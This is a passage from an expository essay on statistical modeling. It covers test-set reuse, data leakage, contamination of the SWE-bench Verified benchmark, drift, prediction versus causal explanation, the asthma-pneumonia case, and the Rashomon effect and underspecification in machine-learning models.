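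*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced most of the drop to the matching step. The replication had shown each image to only about ten workers, so a confusing photo sometimes got a high score by luck. Confusing photos were more common among Flickr's raw photos than in ImageNet, so more of the photos matched from Flickr had scores that were too high. When Engstrom and colleagues showed each image to 40 workers, the workers selected the original images 85.2% of the time and the new ones 80.7%. After they corrected for this bias, 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

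So a figure like 82.9% depends heavily on how the pictures were collected, even when every label is right, though the order of the models depends on it much less. Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) found something similar in more than a hundred contests on Kaggle, a website for prediction competitions. Contestants could check their scores repeatedly on a public leaderboard, but a separate test set, used once, decided the winner. The researchers found little evidence of substantial overfitting when they compared the two rankings.

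### Why reuse did so little harm

Moritz Hardt, who worked on the Kaggle study, calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. The rule in statistics textbooks was to keep the test set locked away, but researchers put it on the internet. Hardt thinks benchmarks worked anyway because their main scientific product is a ranking of models. Researchers built a data set called ImageNot from noisy web images, making it as unlike ImageNet as possible except in size. When they trained the leading ImageNet designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

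The rankings may have survived for several reasons. Researchers mostly pay attention to a new model when it beats the record, so failed attempts have little influence on what others build. Popular models also make many of the same mistakes, so luck has less effect on which one ranks first. In the example of 100 models on 1,000 cases, if the correlation between the models' scores were 0.75 instead of zero, the winner's score would overstate its accuracy by 1.2 points instead of 2.4. Feldman and colleagues proved that reusing a test set does less harm when there are many possible answers, because a random guess is then rarely right and its score reveals less about the correct answers. Recht and colleagues had little evidence to decide between the first two explanations.

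This is a mixed result for Breiman's criterion. Test sets have been better at choosing between models than the theory gave reason to expect. They have been worse at measuring how closely a model imitates the natural process that produced the data, which was the purpose Breiman first gave them.

### Leakage

Scientists who apply machine learning to their own questions often have no independent referee to withhold the test cases. They hold all the data from the start, so information about the test cases can slip into the training. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected reviews that had found this problem, known as *leakage*, in 294 papers across 17 fields. Their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024. Kapoor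 and Narayanan regard these counts as a lower bound, but they can't be read as an error rate because the papers weren't drawn at random.

Some of the mistakes are elementary, such as having no test set or leaving duplicates in both the training and test sets. Others take knowledge of the subject to notice. One study predicted high blood pressure partly from whether the patient took drugs for it. Another tested a method meant for new patients on tissue images from patients also in the training set. A study of autism left out the borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose.

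Civil war prediction is the most telling example for Breiman's argument. Several papers in leading political science journals had reported that complex models such as random forests predicted civil war far better than logistic regression. Kapoor and Narayanan re-examined the 12 papers they found on the subject with complete code and data. Four had leakage, the same four that claimed the complex models clearly did better. In one, the researchers had filled in missing values for the training and test data together, which let information pass between them. After corrections, the advantage disappeared in three and nearly disappeared in the fourth.

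Leakage had also helped the old models, but it helped the flexible ones more. This does not refute Breiman's comparisons, which used other data. Still, when a flexible model beats a simple one by a wide margin, somebody should check the split between training and test data before crediting the model.

Kapoor and Narayanan also found that 9 of the 12 papers gave no significance test or margin of error for their comparisons. One test set contained only 11 outbreaks of civil war. The reported score was 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but the 95% interval ran from 0.66 to 0.95. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend the common task framework where possible, but warn that it can lead researchers in a field to care only about the score.

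### Test sets in 2026

A test set is much harder to hide from a language model trained on a large part of the internet than from contestants in a competition. SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark that OpenAI released in 2024, illustrates the problem. Its 500 problems come from bug reports and feature requests in 12 public Python projects. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and writes a change. The change passes if it satisfies automatic tests that the model cannot see.

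SWE-bench Verified became a standard measure of progress, and the best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. OpenAI abandoned the benchmark that month and explained why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Every leading model it checked could reproduce the original human fix, or details of the problem text word for word, for at least some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so from little more than a task's identification number. OpenAI's own GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. On one of these, the hidden tests required a parameter that the problem never clearly asked for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from the software's release notes.

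Many of the tests were also faulty. Engineers examined 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently, and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests required a function name that the problem did not mention, and others checked for features that it did not ask for. Since OpenAI picked problems that o3 had trouble with, the percentage does not apply to the whole benchmark. But the 82 flawed problems make up 16% of the benchmark's 500, so a model that solved everything else would score about 84%. A much higher score would be a reason to suspect that the model had seen the answers. Epoch AI, an independent research group, now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

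The first failure breaks the rule that test cases must play no part in building the model, and it can happen without anyone deliberately looking at them. Breiman's account leaves out the second failure. He assumed that nature supplies the right answer y, as it does when the question is whether a compound contains chlorine. In SWE-bench Verified, y is the result of a test that a programmer wrote for one particular fix, and that result can be wrong.

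OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder signs of exposure, and called for more problems that experts write privately. Hardt suggests training every model on the same practice material for a task before testing it, so that none is better prepared. That might make the rankings fairer, but it would not fix a test that rejects correct answers.

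## Prediction, explanation and changed conditions

High accuracy on a test set is a good reason to trust a model on more cases of the same kind. Cox's strongest objection to Breiman was that people often want predictions "under quite different conditions from the data". One of his two examples was the future course in the United Kingdom of v-CJD, a fatal brain disease that people catch mainly from infected beef. The other was how much cancer rates in the United States would change if doctors used X-rays 10% less.

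Doctors had identified v-CJD only five years earlier, and nobody knew how long it took to appear after infection, so the first cases were a poor guide to how many would follow. The X-ray question would be hard even with perfect records of every patient, because doctors order X-rays for people who already seem ill, and some of them turn out to have cancer. A model could therefore use the number of X-rays to predict cancer accurately, even on a test set, without showing how many of the cancers the X-rays caused.

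Cox accepted black boxes for short-term forecasting, but expected that even there they would need occasional recalibration. In his rejoinder, Breiman quoted the two examples and agreed with Cox's warning, which he also quoted, that such predictions are tentative without some understanding of the underlying process. He treated both examples as cases of too little data, in which he was willing to use a simple data model. That describes v-CJD well but not the X-rays, where more records of the same kind would not answer the question.

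The concession weakens Breiman's thesis more than he seems to have noticed. He had proposed accuracy on unseen cases as the general measure of how well a model imitates nature, and he told Efron that the more accurate a model is, the more faith one can put in the variables it identifies as important. But Efron had been talking about causes, and in the X-ray example, high accuracy would only increase people's faith in a misleading variable. Breiman's criterion still works for predictions about new cases of the same kind, such as whether the next compound contains chlorine, but the most accurate model may be the wrong one for predicting what would happen if somebody changed something.

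### Credit scores that go out of date

Conditions also change without anyone intervening, which machine learning researchers call *drift*. Hoadley dealt with drift at Fair, Isaac. He wrote that a test sample should represent future customers but is usually a random sample of current ones. The company monitored its scores and built new ones when performance had fallen too far, which happened every 18 to 24 months for some of its main products.

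Even a new score is a little out of date. In Hoadley's simplified example, the score uses a customer's last 12 months of bills and payments to predict whether the customer will avoid serious delinquency over the next six. Analysts can't train on a case until those six months are over, so when the score goes into use, its newest training cases describe customers as they were at least six months earlier. After two years of use, that gap has grown to at least two and a half years.

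Fair, Isaac also tried to make its scores more robust through what it called score engineering. Analysts limited the influence of individual characteristics, required the score to fall as certain kinds of late payment increased, and kept the model as small as they could while it still did well on the test sample. Hoadley preferred models without a dominant variable, since any variable's link to repayment might change. The analysts based these choices on their experience of what tends to change, since results on a random test sample give no reason to make them.

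Drift is usually easier to handle than an untried intervention. As customers pay or fail to pay, the company eventually gets the data it needs to rebuild the score. But data on the effects of a 10% cut in X-rays can't be collected until someone makes the cut.

### When the wrong model predicts better

The statistician Galit Shmueli separated explanation and prediction more carefully than Breiman had. *To Explain or to Predict?* (Shmueli, 2010) defines *explanatory modeling* as using statistical models to test causal explanations, and *predictive modeling* as using a statistical model or an algorithm to predict new or future observations. Like Parzen's division, hers depends on what the analyst wants, so an analyst can use the same regression for either.

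An explanatory study starts with a theory about abstract concepts, for example that trust in an online shop makes people more willing to buy there. Researchers choose survey questions to measure trust and willingness, then test the theory by fitting a model to the answers. In a predictive study, only the measurements matter. Shmueli suspects that social scientists almost always test causal theories with models that measure only association, and that the causal part of the conclusion comes from the theory.

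She also complains that researchers assume that a model that explains well must also predict well, and that they rarely check. She and a colleague searched 1,072 papers from two leading information systems journals. They found 52 empirical papers with predictive claims, but only seven of those included a properly built or tested predictive model.

The opposite inference, that the model with better predictions is closer to the truth, can fail too. Suppose ozone y depends on temperature x₁ and sunshine x₂ in exactly this way:

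$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2 + \varepsilon$$

A team has n days of data and compares this true formula with a shorter one that leaves out sunshine. It judges both by their average squared error on new ozone readings from days with the same weather as those in the sample. Estimating the sunshine weight from noisy data adds σ²/n to the error, where σ² is the variance of the noise, so the short formula saves that amount. But it loses the part of sunshine's effect that temperature can't stand in for. With one dropped predictor, the general condition that Shmueli reports says the short formula predicts better when

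$$\beta_2^2\, s_2^2\,(1-\rho^2) \;<\; \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

Here s₂² is the variance of sunshine and ρ is the correlation between sunshine and temperature. If β₂ = 0.2, s₂ = 1, ρ = 0.9 and σ = 1, the left side is 0.0076, and the false formula predicts better until n reaches about 132.

| Days in the sample | Squared error, true formula | Squared error, short formula |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.060 | 1.048 |
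| 132 | 1.023 | 1.023 |
| 1,000 | 1.003 | 1.010 |

The differences are small because noise accounts for 1.000 of every figure. But with 50 days of data, a team that picked the better predictor would, on average, pick the short formula, which gives sunshine no effect. That formula also attributes some of sunshine's effect to temperature, so its temperature weight is too high by 0.18 on average, however many days of data the team collects.

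More data solve the first problem, since the true formula predicts better when fitted to a large enough sample. But they don't keep the short formula accurate if conditions change. Suppose the team fits both formulas to 1,000 days of data, and then temperature and sunshine become unrelated, perhaps because of smoke. The true formula's error rises from 1.003 to 1.012, and the short formula's from 1.010 to 1.074. A test set from the original 1,000 days would have shown almost no difference between them.

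Shmueli still wants scientists to do more prediction. A purely predictive model can show how predictable something is. If the best causal theory predicts much worse than that model, there is probably more to discover.

### Efron's prostate cancer study

Efron returned to the dispute in *Prediction, Estimation, and Attribution* (2020), almost twenty years after his comment. He admitted that Breiman had been "more prescient than me" about the rise of prediction algorithms. He then tried them on data from a small medical study that measured the activity of 6,033 genes in 52 men with prostate cancer and 50 without.

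He split the men at random into two groups of 51, trained a random forest on one, and tested it on the other. The forest made one mistake, an error rate of 2%. He repeated the random split a hundred times and put the typical error rate at 3.7%. Boosting, a method that adds up many very small trees, made two mistakes. A neural network with 780,736 parameters made seven or eight.

Efron then asked which genes the forest relied on. The program scores each gene's importance by how much the gene helped to separate the two groups of men in the forest's trees. Only 348 genes scored above zero. He deleted the top-scoring genes, trained a new forest, and counted its mistakes.

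| Top genes deleted | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 348 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes among 51 men | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The last forest, built without the 348 genes that the first one used, relied on 364 others and made no mistakes. When Efron deleted those too, another forest made one mistake. Evidently many genes are weakly related to the cancer, and almost any large collection of them is enough for prediction. A doctor might be happy with that, but a biologist looking for the genes behind the disease would learn little from the first forest's list.

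Efron thinks prediction is an easier task. With 25 measurements scattered in a bell curve around an unknown average, the median's squared error is 57% larger than the mean's when estimating that average, but only 2% larger when predicting the next measurement. Most of the prediction error comes from the scatter of the new measurement, which neither method can reduce. Efron also analyzed an idealized gene study in which the useful genes all have the same effect. Accurate prediction is possible when the number of useful genes is on the order of the square root of the number of useless ones. Identifying the useful genes individually takes many more of them, a number that grows in proportion to the number of useless ones.

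He then split the men by ID number instead of at random, training the forest on those with the lowest numbers and testing it on those with the highest, again with 26 patients and 25 healthy men in each group. The forest made 12 mistakes, an error rate of 24%, compared with at most seven on the random splits. Boosting made 14.

Efron suggests that the study may have enrolled the men in ID order while its methods changed slightly. In slides for a talk with the same title, he called the two groups the earliest and latest subjects. He is more cautious in the paper, where the evidence is mixed. One of the main patterns in the gene data rose with ID number among the healthy men but not among the patients. Still, the result shows that the low-numbered and high-numbered men differed in some way that affected the forest's predictions, and that random splits had hidden this difference.

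To show how this could happen, Efron made up a study with 400 subjects, one a day, who alternately got a treatment or a control. Each of 200 genes was pure noise except during occasional 30-day episodes, when it was higher in one group and lower in the other. The group with the higher readings was picked at random for each episode. A random forest trained to tell treated subjects from controls misclassified 19% of a random test set, because almost every test day had training days close by. When it was trained on the first 320 days and tested on the last 80, it misclassified about 45%, not much better than guessing.

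He calls such predictors *ephemeral*. He conjectures that prediction algorithms, which combine many weak predictors, are more likely to depend on them than traditional methods, which look for a few strong ones. For comparison, his logistic regression for predicting deaths among 812 very sick newborns in an African hospital had an error rate of 20% in cross-validation and 22% on 246 babies from the following year. But he gives no second-year result for a random forest and no result for a traditional method on the prostate data split by ID, so he does not compare the two kinds of method under the same change.

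His practical advice doesn't depend on the conjecture. When a model has to work on later cases, the test set should contain later cases, as Breiman's did in the ozone project. Astronomers who want to use a model on distant supernovas should test it on the most distant ones they have. Such a test set is better than a random split, but it covers only changes that already appear in the data.

Breiman's coauthor Jerome Friedman replied to Efron with two of Efron's Stanford colleagues. In *Discussion of "Prediction, Estimation, and Attribution" by Bradley Efron*, Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani (2020) appreciated many of the arguments but saw "more of a continuum" between old and new methods, and thought each could improve the other. Efron also tried the lasso, a form of regression that sets most of the weights to zero, and his result fits this view. The lasso predicted much worse than the forest,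 with 13 mistakes on the random split, but the 29 genes it picked out differed strongly between patients and healthy men.

### Asthma and pneumonia

In the 1990s, researchers in Pittsburgh wanted to help doctors decide which pneumonia patients they could safely treat at home. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) compared eight methods on records from 78 hospitals. The methods included logistic regression, a neural network and a program that writes if–then rules. The researchers trained them on 9,847 randomly chosen patients and tested them on the other 4,352. Among the roughly 30% of patients that each method rated most likely to survive, fewer than 1.5% died.

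The rule-writing program also found that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. Rich Caruana, who had worked on the project, later explained with Lou and other colleagues in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that the pattern was real. Hospitals usually sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than average. None of the 46 clinical variables recorded this treatment, so the program linked the better survival to asthma itself.

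A test set could not reveal the danger. In a hypothetical hospital, 5% of asthma patients die when treated in intensive care, but 20% would die at home, while 11% of other patients die in the hospital. A model trained on the hospital's records gives asthma patients a 5% risk and puts them among the first to send home. The 5% estimate also holds on the test set, because the asthma patients in it went to intensive care too. Deleting the asthma variable would make the model safer to use but less accurate on the test set.

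The researchers knew their data had this kind of weakness. In *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) produced rules that labeled 1,521 test patients low-risk. Of these, 15 died, which met the doctors' target of about 1%. But all of these patients had been in the hospital. Ambrosino and colleagues warned that using the rules meant assuming such patients would die no more often at home. They planned to check this with another study including outpatients, and Cooper and colleagues called for randomized trials if possible.

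The neural network was the most accurate model, but the researchers decided not to use it on patients because they worried it had learned other patterns like the asthma one that nobody had noticed. They could have fixed the asthma problem by removing the variable or retraining the network without asthma patients. But if pregnant women also got especially intensive treatment, for instance, the network might have learned to recommend sending them home. The logistic regression had picked up the asthma pattern too, but anyone could see the weight on asthma and change it.

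Reading the model helped only because somebody knew enough medicine to find the asthma rule absurd. In 2015 Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer kind of readable model to the same patients and found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk. They suspected the same cause but wanted to investigate further before removing those terms.

Whether the original model is wrong depends on its use. Caruana (2022) pointed out in slides for a talk that it is a good model for health insurers but needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatments. An insurer wants to know how many asthma patients will die under the care they normally get, whereas a doctor is considering changing that care.

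### Black boxes inside causal estimates

The computer scientist Judea Pearl has a notation for this difference:

$$P(y \mid x) \qquad \text{and} \qquad P(y \mid do(x))$$

The probability of outcome y among cases where x happens to hold can differ from its probability if somebody makes x hold. For example, doctors may choose to send the healthiest patients home, so the death rate among those patients can be much lower than it would be if doctors sent everyone home. Researchers can use an ordinary test set to check only the first probability.

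In 2001 Pearl assumed that Breiman was separating descriptive models from causal ones, but when he reread Breiman's paper he concluded that both cultures were descriptive. Pearl (2020), in *Causally Colored Reflections on Leo Breiman's "Statistical Modeling"*, says Breiman's paper offers no help to someone who wants to guide a policy, which requires experimental data or assumptions about what an experiment would show. But he thinks Breiman was right to separate fitting the data from interpreting it. In Pearl's view, once analysts have used a causal model to decide what to estimate and how to remove the bias, they can safely leave the predictions to a black box.

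Two families of methods put this division of labor into practice. Victor Chernozhukov and colleagues introduced *double machine learning* in the 2010s, and Mark van der Laan and colleagues have developed *targeted learning* since 2006. Suppose the Pittsburgh researchers had had records of patients treated at home as well. Let t be 1 for hospital treatment and 0 for home, x the patient's condition, and y the outcome. The simplest version of double machine learning assumes

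$$y = \theta t + g(x) + \varepsilon$$

where θ is the effect of hospital treatment and g can have any shape. An analyst sets aside some of the patients and trains two black boxes on the rest, one to predict y from x and the other to predict t from x. For each patient set aside, the analyst subtracts the predictions from the actual values. This leaves ỹ, the unexpected part of the outcome, and t̃, the part of the treatment decision that the patient's recorded condition does not explain. After every patient has had a turn in the group set aside, the estimate is

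$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum \tilde t\,\tilde y}{\sum \tilde t^{\,2}}$$

The black boxes will make mistakes, but these affect the estimate mainly through products of two errors, which are much smaller than the errors themselves. With a million patients and typical errors of 0.01 in both predictions, the products are around 0.0001, while the sampling error is around 0.001. The analyst can then attach an ordinary margin of error to θ̂, even though nobody understands the black boxes. This works in large samples if the errors of both boxes shrink faster than roughly n^(−1/4) as the sample size n grows.

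Targeted learning starts with a black box that predicts each patient's outcome under both treatments. It then uses a second model, which estimates how likely each patient was to get each treatment, to shift those predictions slightly and remove bias from the estimated average effect. In large samples, this estimate is accurate if either model is correct. A valid margin of error usually requires both models to be fairly accurate.

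Held-out cases are useful here for choosing good black boxes, much as Breiman recommended, but they can't test the main assumption that x includes everything that affected both the treatment decision and the outcome. If doctors admitted patients who looked frail and nobody recorded frailty, hospital treatment would look more harmful than it is. A bigger sample would shrink the margin of error but wouldn't correct this bias.

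The methods also need similar patients who got different treatments. In the real Pittsburgh data, every patient was in the hospital, so t̃ would be zero for all of them and the formula would give zero divided by zero. If the data had included some patients treated at home, but none with asthma, the formula would have produced a number, but applying it to asthma patients would depend entirely on the assumption that hospital treatment helps them as much as it helps everyone else.

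## Many equally accurate models

Two of the random forests in Efron's prostate study had no genes in common and predicted about equally well. This is an example of what Breiman called the *Rashomon effect*, the existence of "a multitude of different descriptions" with about the same minimum error rate. The name comes from a Japanese film in which four people witness the same incident and later give a court the same facts but very different stories.

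His simplest example is a linear regression in which an analyst wants the best five of 30 variables. There are

$$\binom{30}{5} = 142{,}506$$

ways to choose them. Analysts usually take the choice with the lowest error, but many others generally come within 1% of it. Breiman illustrated this with three equations whose errors are that close:

$$y = 2.1 + 3.8x_3 - 0.6x_8 + 83.2x_{12} - 2.1x_{17} + 3.2x_{27}$$

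$$y = -8.9 + 4.6x_5 + 0.01x_6 + 12.0x_{15} + 17.5x_{21} + 0.2x_{22}$$

$$y = -76.7 + 9.3x_2 + 22.0x_7 - 13.2x_8 + 3.4x_{11} + 7.2x_{28}$$

Only x₈ appears more than once, and its weight is −0.6 in one equation and −13.2 in another.

Breiman saw the same thing in flexible models. When he removed a random 2–3% of the training data, he could get a quite different decision tree with almost the same test error. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on simple data with three inputs, changing only the random starting weights, and got 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error. He described these experiments in a few sentences and gave no error rates, so they show that the effect exists but not how common it is. Hoadley had also seen this in business. Every version of his Fat Scorecard that used 27 to 36 of the 36 available characteristics did equally well on the test sample, so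 he kept the smallest.

### Whether any of the models describes nature

Breiman used the effect to argue against data models. Suppose two statisticians fit different models to the same data, and both models pass the usual checks but describe different mechanisms. Neither statistician can claim to have found nature's mechanism just because their model fits, since the other's model fits too.

The conclusion is about fit alone, and an analyst may have other reasons to prefer a model. The models may also differ less than they seem to. Parzen noted in his comment that correlated inputs can act as proxies for each other, so different regressions can fit equally well. If x₃ and x₅ are nearly identical, an equation can use either one and predict about equally well, though the choice matters a great deal to someone who plans to change x₃.

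Even when the data model is true, different parameter values can fit the data equally well and give very different forecasts. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, simulated an epidemic from a textbook model and then fitted the same model to the early case counts. If the transmission rate is β and the average infectious period is D days, infections initially grow at the rate β − 1/D, and the early case counts determine only this difference. For example, β = 0.2 with D = 10 and β = 0.6 with D = 2 both give growth of 0.1 per day, but at the peak about 15% of the population is infected at once in the first case and about 1.5% in the second. Epidemiologists choose between such forecasts with outside evidence, such as studies of how long patients stay infectious, which provides the link with background knowledge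 that Cox wanted from a model.

Breiman's argument applies to anyone who infers a mechanism from a model because it predicts well, including users of algorithmic models. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, says that algorithmic modelers avoid this flaw because they do not claim to capture how the data arose. (She also argues that where many good models exist, some are likely to be simple.) But Breiman wrote that algorithmic models can "provide better information about the underlying mechanism", and his own examples of the Rashomon effect included trees and a neural network. If two forests predict equally well from different genes, test-set accuracy gives no basis for choosing between them. Rankings of important variables can be unstable for the same reason.

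### How often equally accurate models can disagree

Some equally accurate models work differently inside but give every case the same answer. Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022), in *Model Multiplicity*, call this procedural multiplicity, and use *predictive multiplicity* for models that give some cases different answers. The disagreement has a limit, because two models can disagree about a case only if at least one of them is wrong. If their error rates are e₁ and e₂, then

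$$P\big(f_1(x)\neq f_2(x)\big)\;\le\; e_1+e_2$$

Two yes–no classifiers that are each 90% accurate can disagree on up to 20% of cases, if they are never wrong on the same case. They disagree on 18% if their mistakes are independent, and on none if they make exactly the same mistakes.

*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) gives an example with 100 cases in four groups of 25, and four linear classifiers that each misclassify all of a different group. Every classifier is 75% accurate, and any two disagree on 50 cases, the most possible at that accuracy. Every case gets a "yes" from at least one classifier and a "no" from another.

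Marx and colleagues therefore use two measures. *Discrepancy* is the largest share of predictions that would change if the analyst switched to a single competing model, and here it is 50%. *Ambiguity* is the share of people whose prediction would change under at least one competing model, and here it is 100%.

The limit on disagreement falls as accuracy rises, but Black and colleagues argue that disagreement itself may increase. A more flexible model draws a more intricate boundary between "yes" and "no", so small changes in training can move the boundary in more places. In their illustration, a straight boundary is about 75% accurate and a winding one 92%, so the limits are 50% and 16%. Disagreement can still be higher with the flexible method, because it may come close to its limit, while a method that draws nearly the same straight line every time will stay far below 50%.

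### Decisions that depend on the choice of model

Marx and colleagues measured how much similarly accurate models disagree, using data on 5,380 people that the news organization ProPublica had gathered to study COMPAS, a tool for predicting rearrest. The best linear classifier based on 18 yes–no characteristics, such as being under 25 or having prior offenses, had an error rate of about 33%. They then searched for other linear classifiers with an error rate at most one percentage point higher. One of these gave 17% of people a different prediction than the best classifier did, and 44% of people would have received a different prediction from at least one of them.

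Across eight data sets on rearrest and missed court dates, the ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%. In the data on violent crime, it was 72.9% for African-Americans and 37.2% for white people.

These models were not very accurate, which left a lot of room for them to disagree. But an analyst who just tried a few alternatives would have missed most of the disagreement. When the researchers fitted 1,100 logistic regressions with different settings to the first data set, they found an ambiguity of only 10%.

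Black and colleagues think this makes decisions hard to justify. A lender can tell a rejected applicant that it used the most accurate model available, but that doesn't explain the rejection if an equally accurate model would have approved the loan. They distinguish an arbitrary choice, which someone makes without thinking or without knowing there was a choice, from a deliberate lottery, which can be a fair way to allocate public housing among equally needy applicants. The philosophers Creel and Hellman, whose work Black and colleagues discuss, think arbitrariness is a problem only when every lender uses the same algorithm and the same person is rejected everywhere. That view is reasonable for loans if lenders do use different models, but it is little help to a defendant, who cannot try another court.

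Lenders can also choose among equally accurate models. Black, Koepke and colleagues, in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, argue that companies using algorithms in housing, employment and credit should have a duty to look for models that discriminate less. This is a good reason to prefer one accurate model to another, but it may not narrow the choice to one. When Marx and colleagues looked for the smallest racial gap in accuracy among their competing COMPAS models, 102 came within one percentage point of the best.

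As *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) points out, most of this research compares models' outputs without checking whether the differences affect the people who make the final decisions. If a judge ignores the score, for example, the choice of model does not affect the judge's decision.

### Networks that differ only in their random seed

D'Amour and 39 colleagues, mostly from Google, in effect repeated Breiman's neural network experiment on a large scale. They call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can produce many models with equal accuracy on the usual test set. They trained the same network many times on the same data, usually changing only the *random seed*, a number that determines random choices such as the starting weights. After confirming that the copies did equally well on ordinary test cases, they ran *stress tests*, which check behavior that matters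 in use but that the ordinary test set does not measure.

In one experiment they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet. They also trained 30 copies of BiT, a larger network, starting each copy from the same network already trained on a bigger photo collection. The stress tests used distorted ImageNet pictures and ObjectNet, a set of photos of familiar objects in varied settings and positions. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation across copies in parentheses.

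| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The evidence of underspecification is the spread in accuracy between copies, not the drop in average accuracy, which is a familiar weakness of image networks. For ResNet-50, the spread was more than 20 times as large on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. A copy's score on ordinary ImageNet pictures barely predicted how well it would handle the distortions. Two copies of ResNet-50 disagreed on 16% of ordinary ImageNet pictures, well below the limit of about 48%, so they must have made many of the same mistakes. On ObjectNet they disagreed on 51%.

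The medical results were less dramatic. Ten copies of a network for detecting diabetic eye disease varied more on photos from a type of camera that wasn't in the training data than on the standard test set. Ten copies of a skin-condition classifier varied more than expected by chance for one skin type, but the researchers called that result exploratory.

The effect was clearer in language models. The researchers trained five copies of BERT, a language model from 2018, and adapted each one 20 times to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All 100 versions were between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate. To see how much each version relied on gender stereotypes, they correlated its tendency to link "she" or "he" to a profession with the share of women in that profession. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, and a version's accuracy did not predict its correlation well.

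The effect also appeared without a neural network, when the team built 1,000 linear formulas that predict eye pressure from genes. Many genetic variants are nearly interchangeable, so each formula used a different set of them, much as in Breiman's example of choosing five variables out of 30. The formulas did about equally well on British test subjects, but their accuracy varied far more on people classed as non-British.

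Underspecification is a different problem from the asthma pattern in the Pittsburgh pneumonia data. A model of that data had to include the misleading pattern to predict as accurately as possible, so retraining it with another seed would not have helped. With pixelated images, some copies of a model did better than others without being less accurate on ordinary images. A developer could keep those copies, but would first have to think of the right stress test.

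In *Revisiting Rashomon*, D'Amour (2021) says he thinks the Rashomon effect grew stronger as models became more accurate, because researchers gained accuracy by searching ever larger families of models. One might have expected the effect to fade, he wrote, since a model that closely imitated nature might have to work the way nature does. He realized only after the project that Breiman had already described a small version of its experiment.

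The evidence on newer language models is mixed. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) compared 50 training runs, with ten seeds at each of five model sizes. Training generally went very similarly across seeds, apart from a few outlier runs. But *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) found that when researchers *fine-tuned* language models, or trained them further for particular tasks, both the overall scores and the answers to individual test items varied significantly with the seed.

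Neither result is strong evidence about today's largest models. The biggest PolyPythias model has 410 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Even fine-tuning a large model is expensive, and *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that comparisons across several seeds are rare for this reason.

### Evidence that large networks converge

Some researchers think that large networks are becoming more alike. A network turns each input into a list of numbers, its *representation* of that input. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, compared networks by asking which inputs each one treats as similar. For every picture i, they found the k pictures with the closest representations in one network, N₁(i), and in the other, N₂(i), and measured the overlap:

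$$\text{alignment}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_1(i)\cap N_2(i)|}{k}$$

If two networks agree on four of each picture's ten nearest neighbors, their alignment is 0.4. Among 78 vision networks, those that could solve more kinds of visual tasks were more aligned with each other. Another test compared vision networks given Wikipedia pictures with language models given the captions. The better a language model predicted text, the more its nearest neighbors for a caption matched a vision network's nearest neighbors for the corresponding picture.

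Huh and colleagues suggest that each additional task rules out some representations, so fewer are possible for a network that can do many tasks. They expect the remaining ones to approach a shared statistical model of reality, which they call "platonic" after Plato's ideal reality behind appearances. If they are right, Breiman may have found 32 solutions because his networks were small and had a single simple task.

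Later work has supported the trend more than the explanation. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but reports that there is no consensus on what the networks are converging to and that different measures of similarity give inconsistent results. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) found some convergence among networks that predict how a visual scene will change, but the convergence depended on their architecture. Huh and colleagues also point out that different senses carry different information. Touch can convey an object's shape but not its color, so a network trained on touch could not converge completely with one trained on pictures.

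Even strong convergence would not rule out underspecification. The alignment score is an average over many inputs, and two networks can have similar representations but use them differently. The 30 BiT copies all started from the same trained network, so their representations were probably very similar, yet their accuracy still varied noticeably on images with altered contrast. Networks trained on similar data could also converge on the same misleading shortcut, so their agreement is weak evidence that they have found nature's mechanism.

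### Averaging the models

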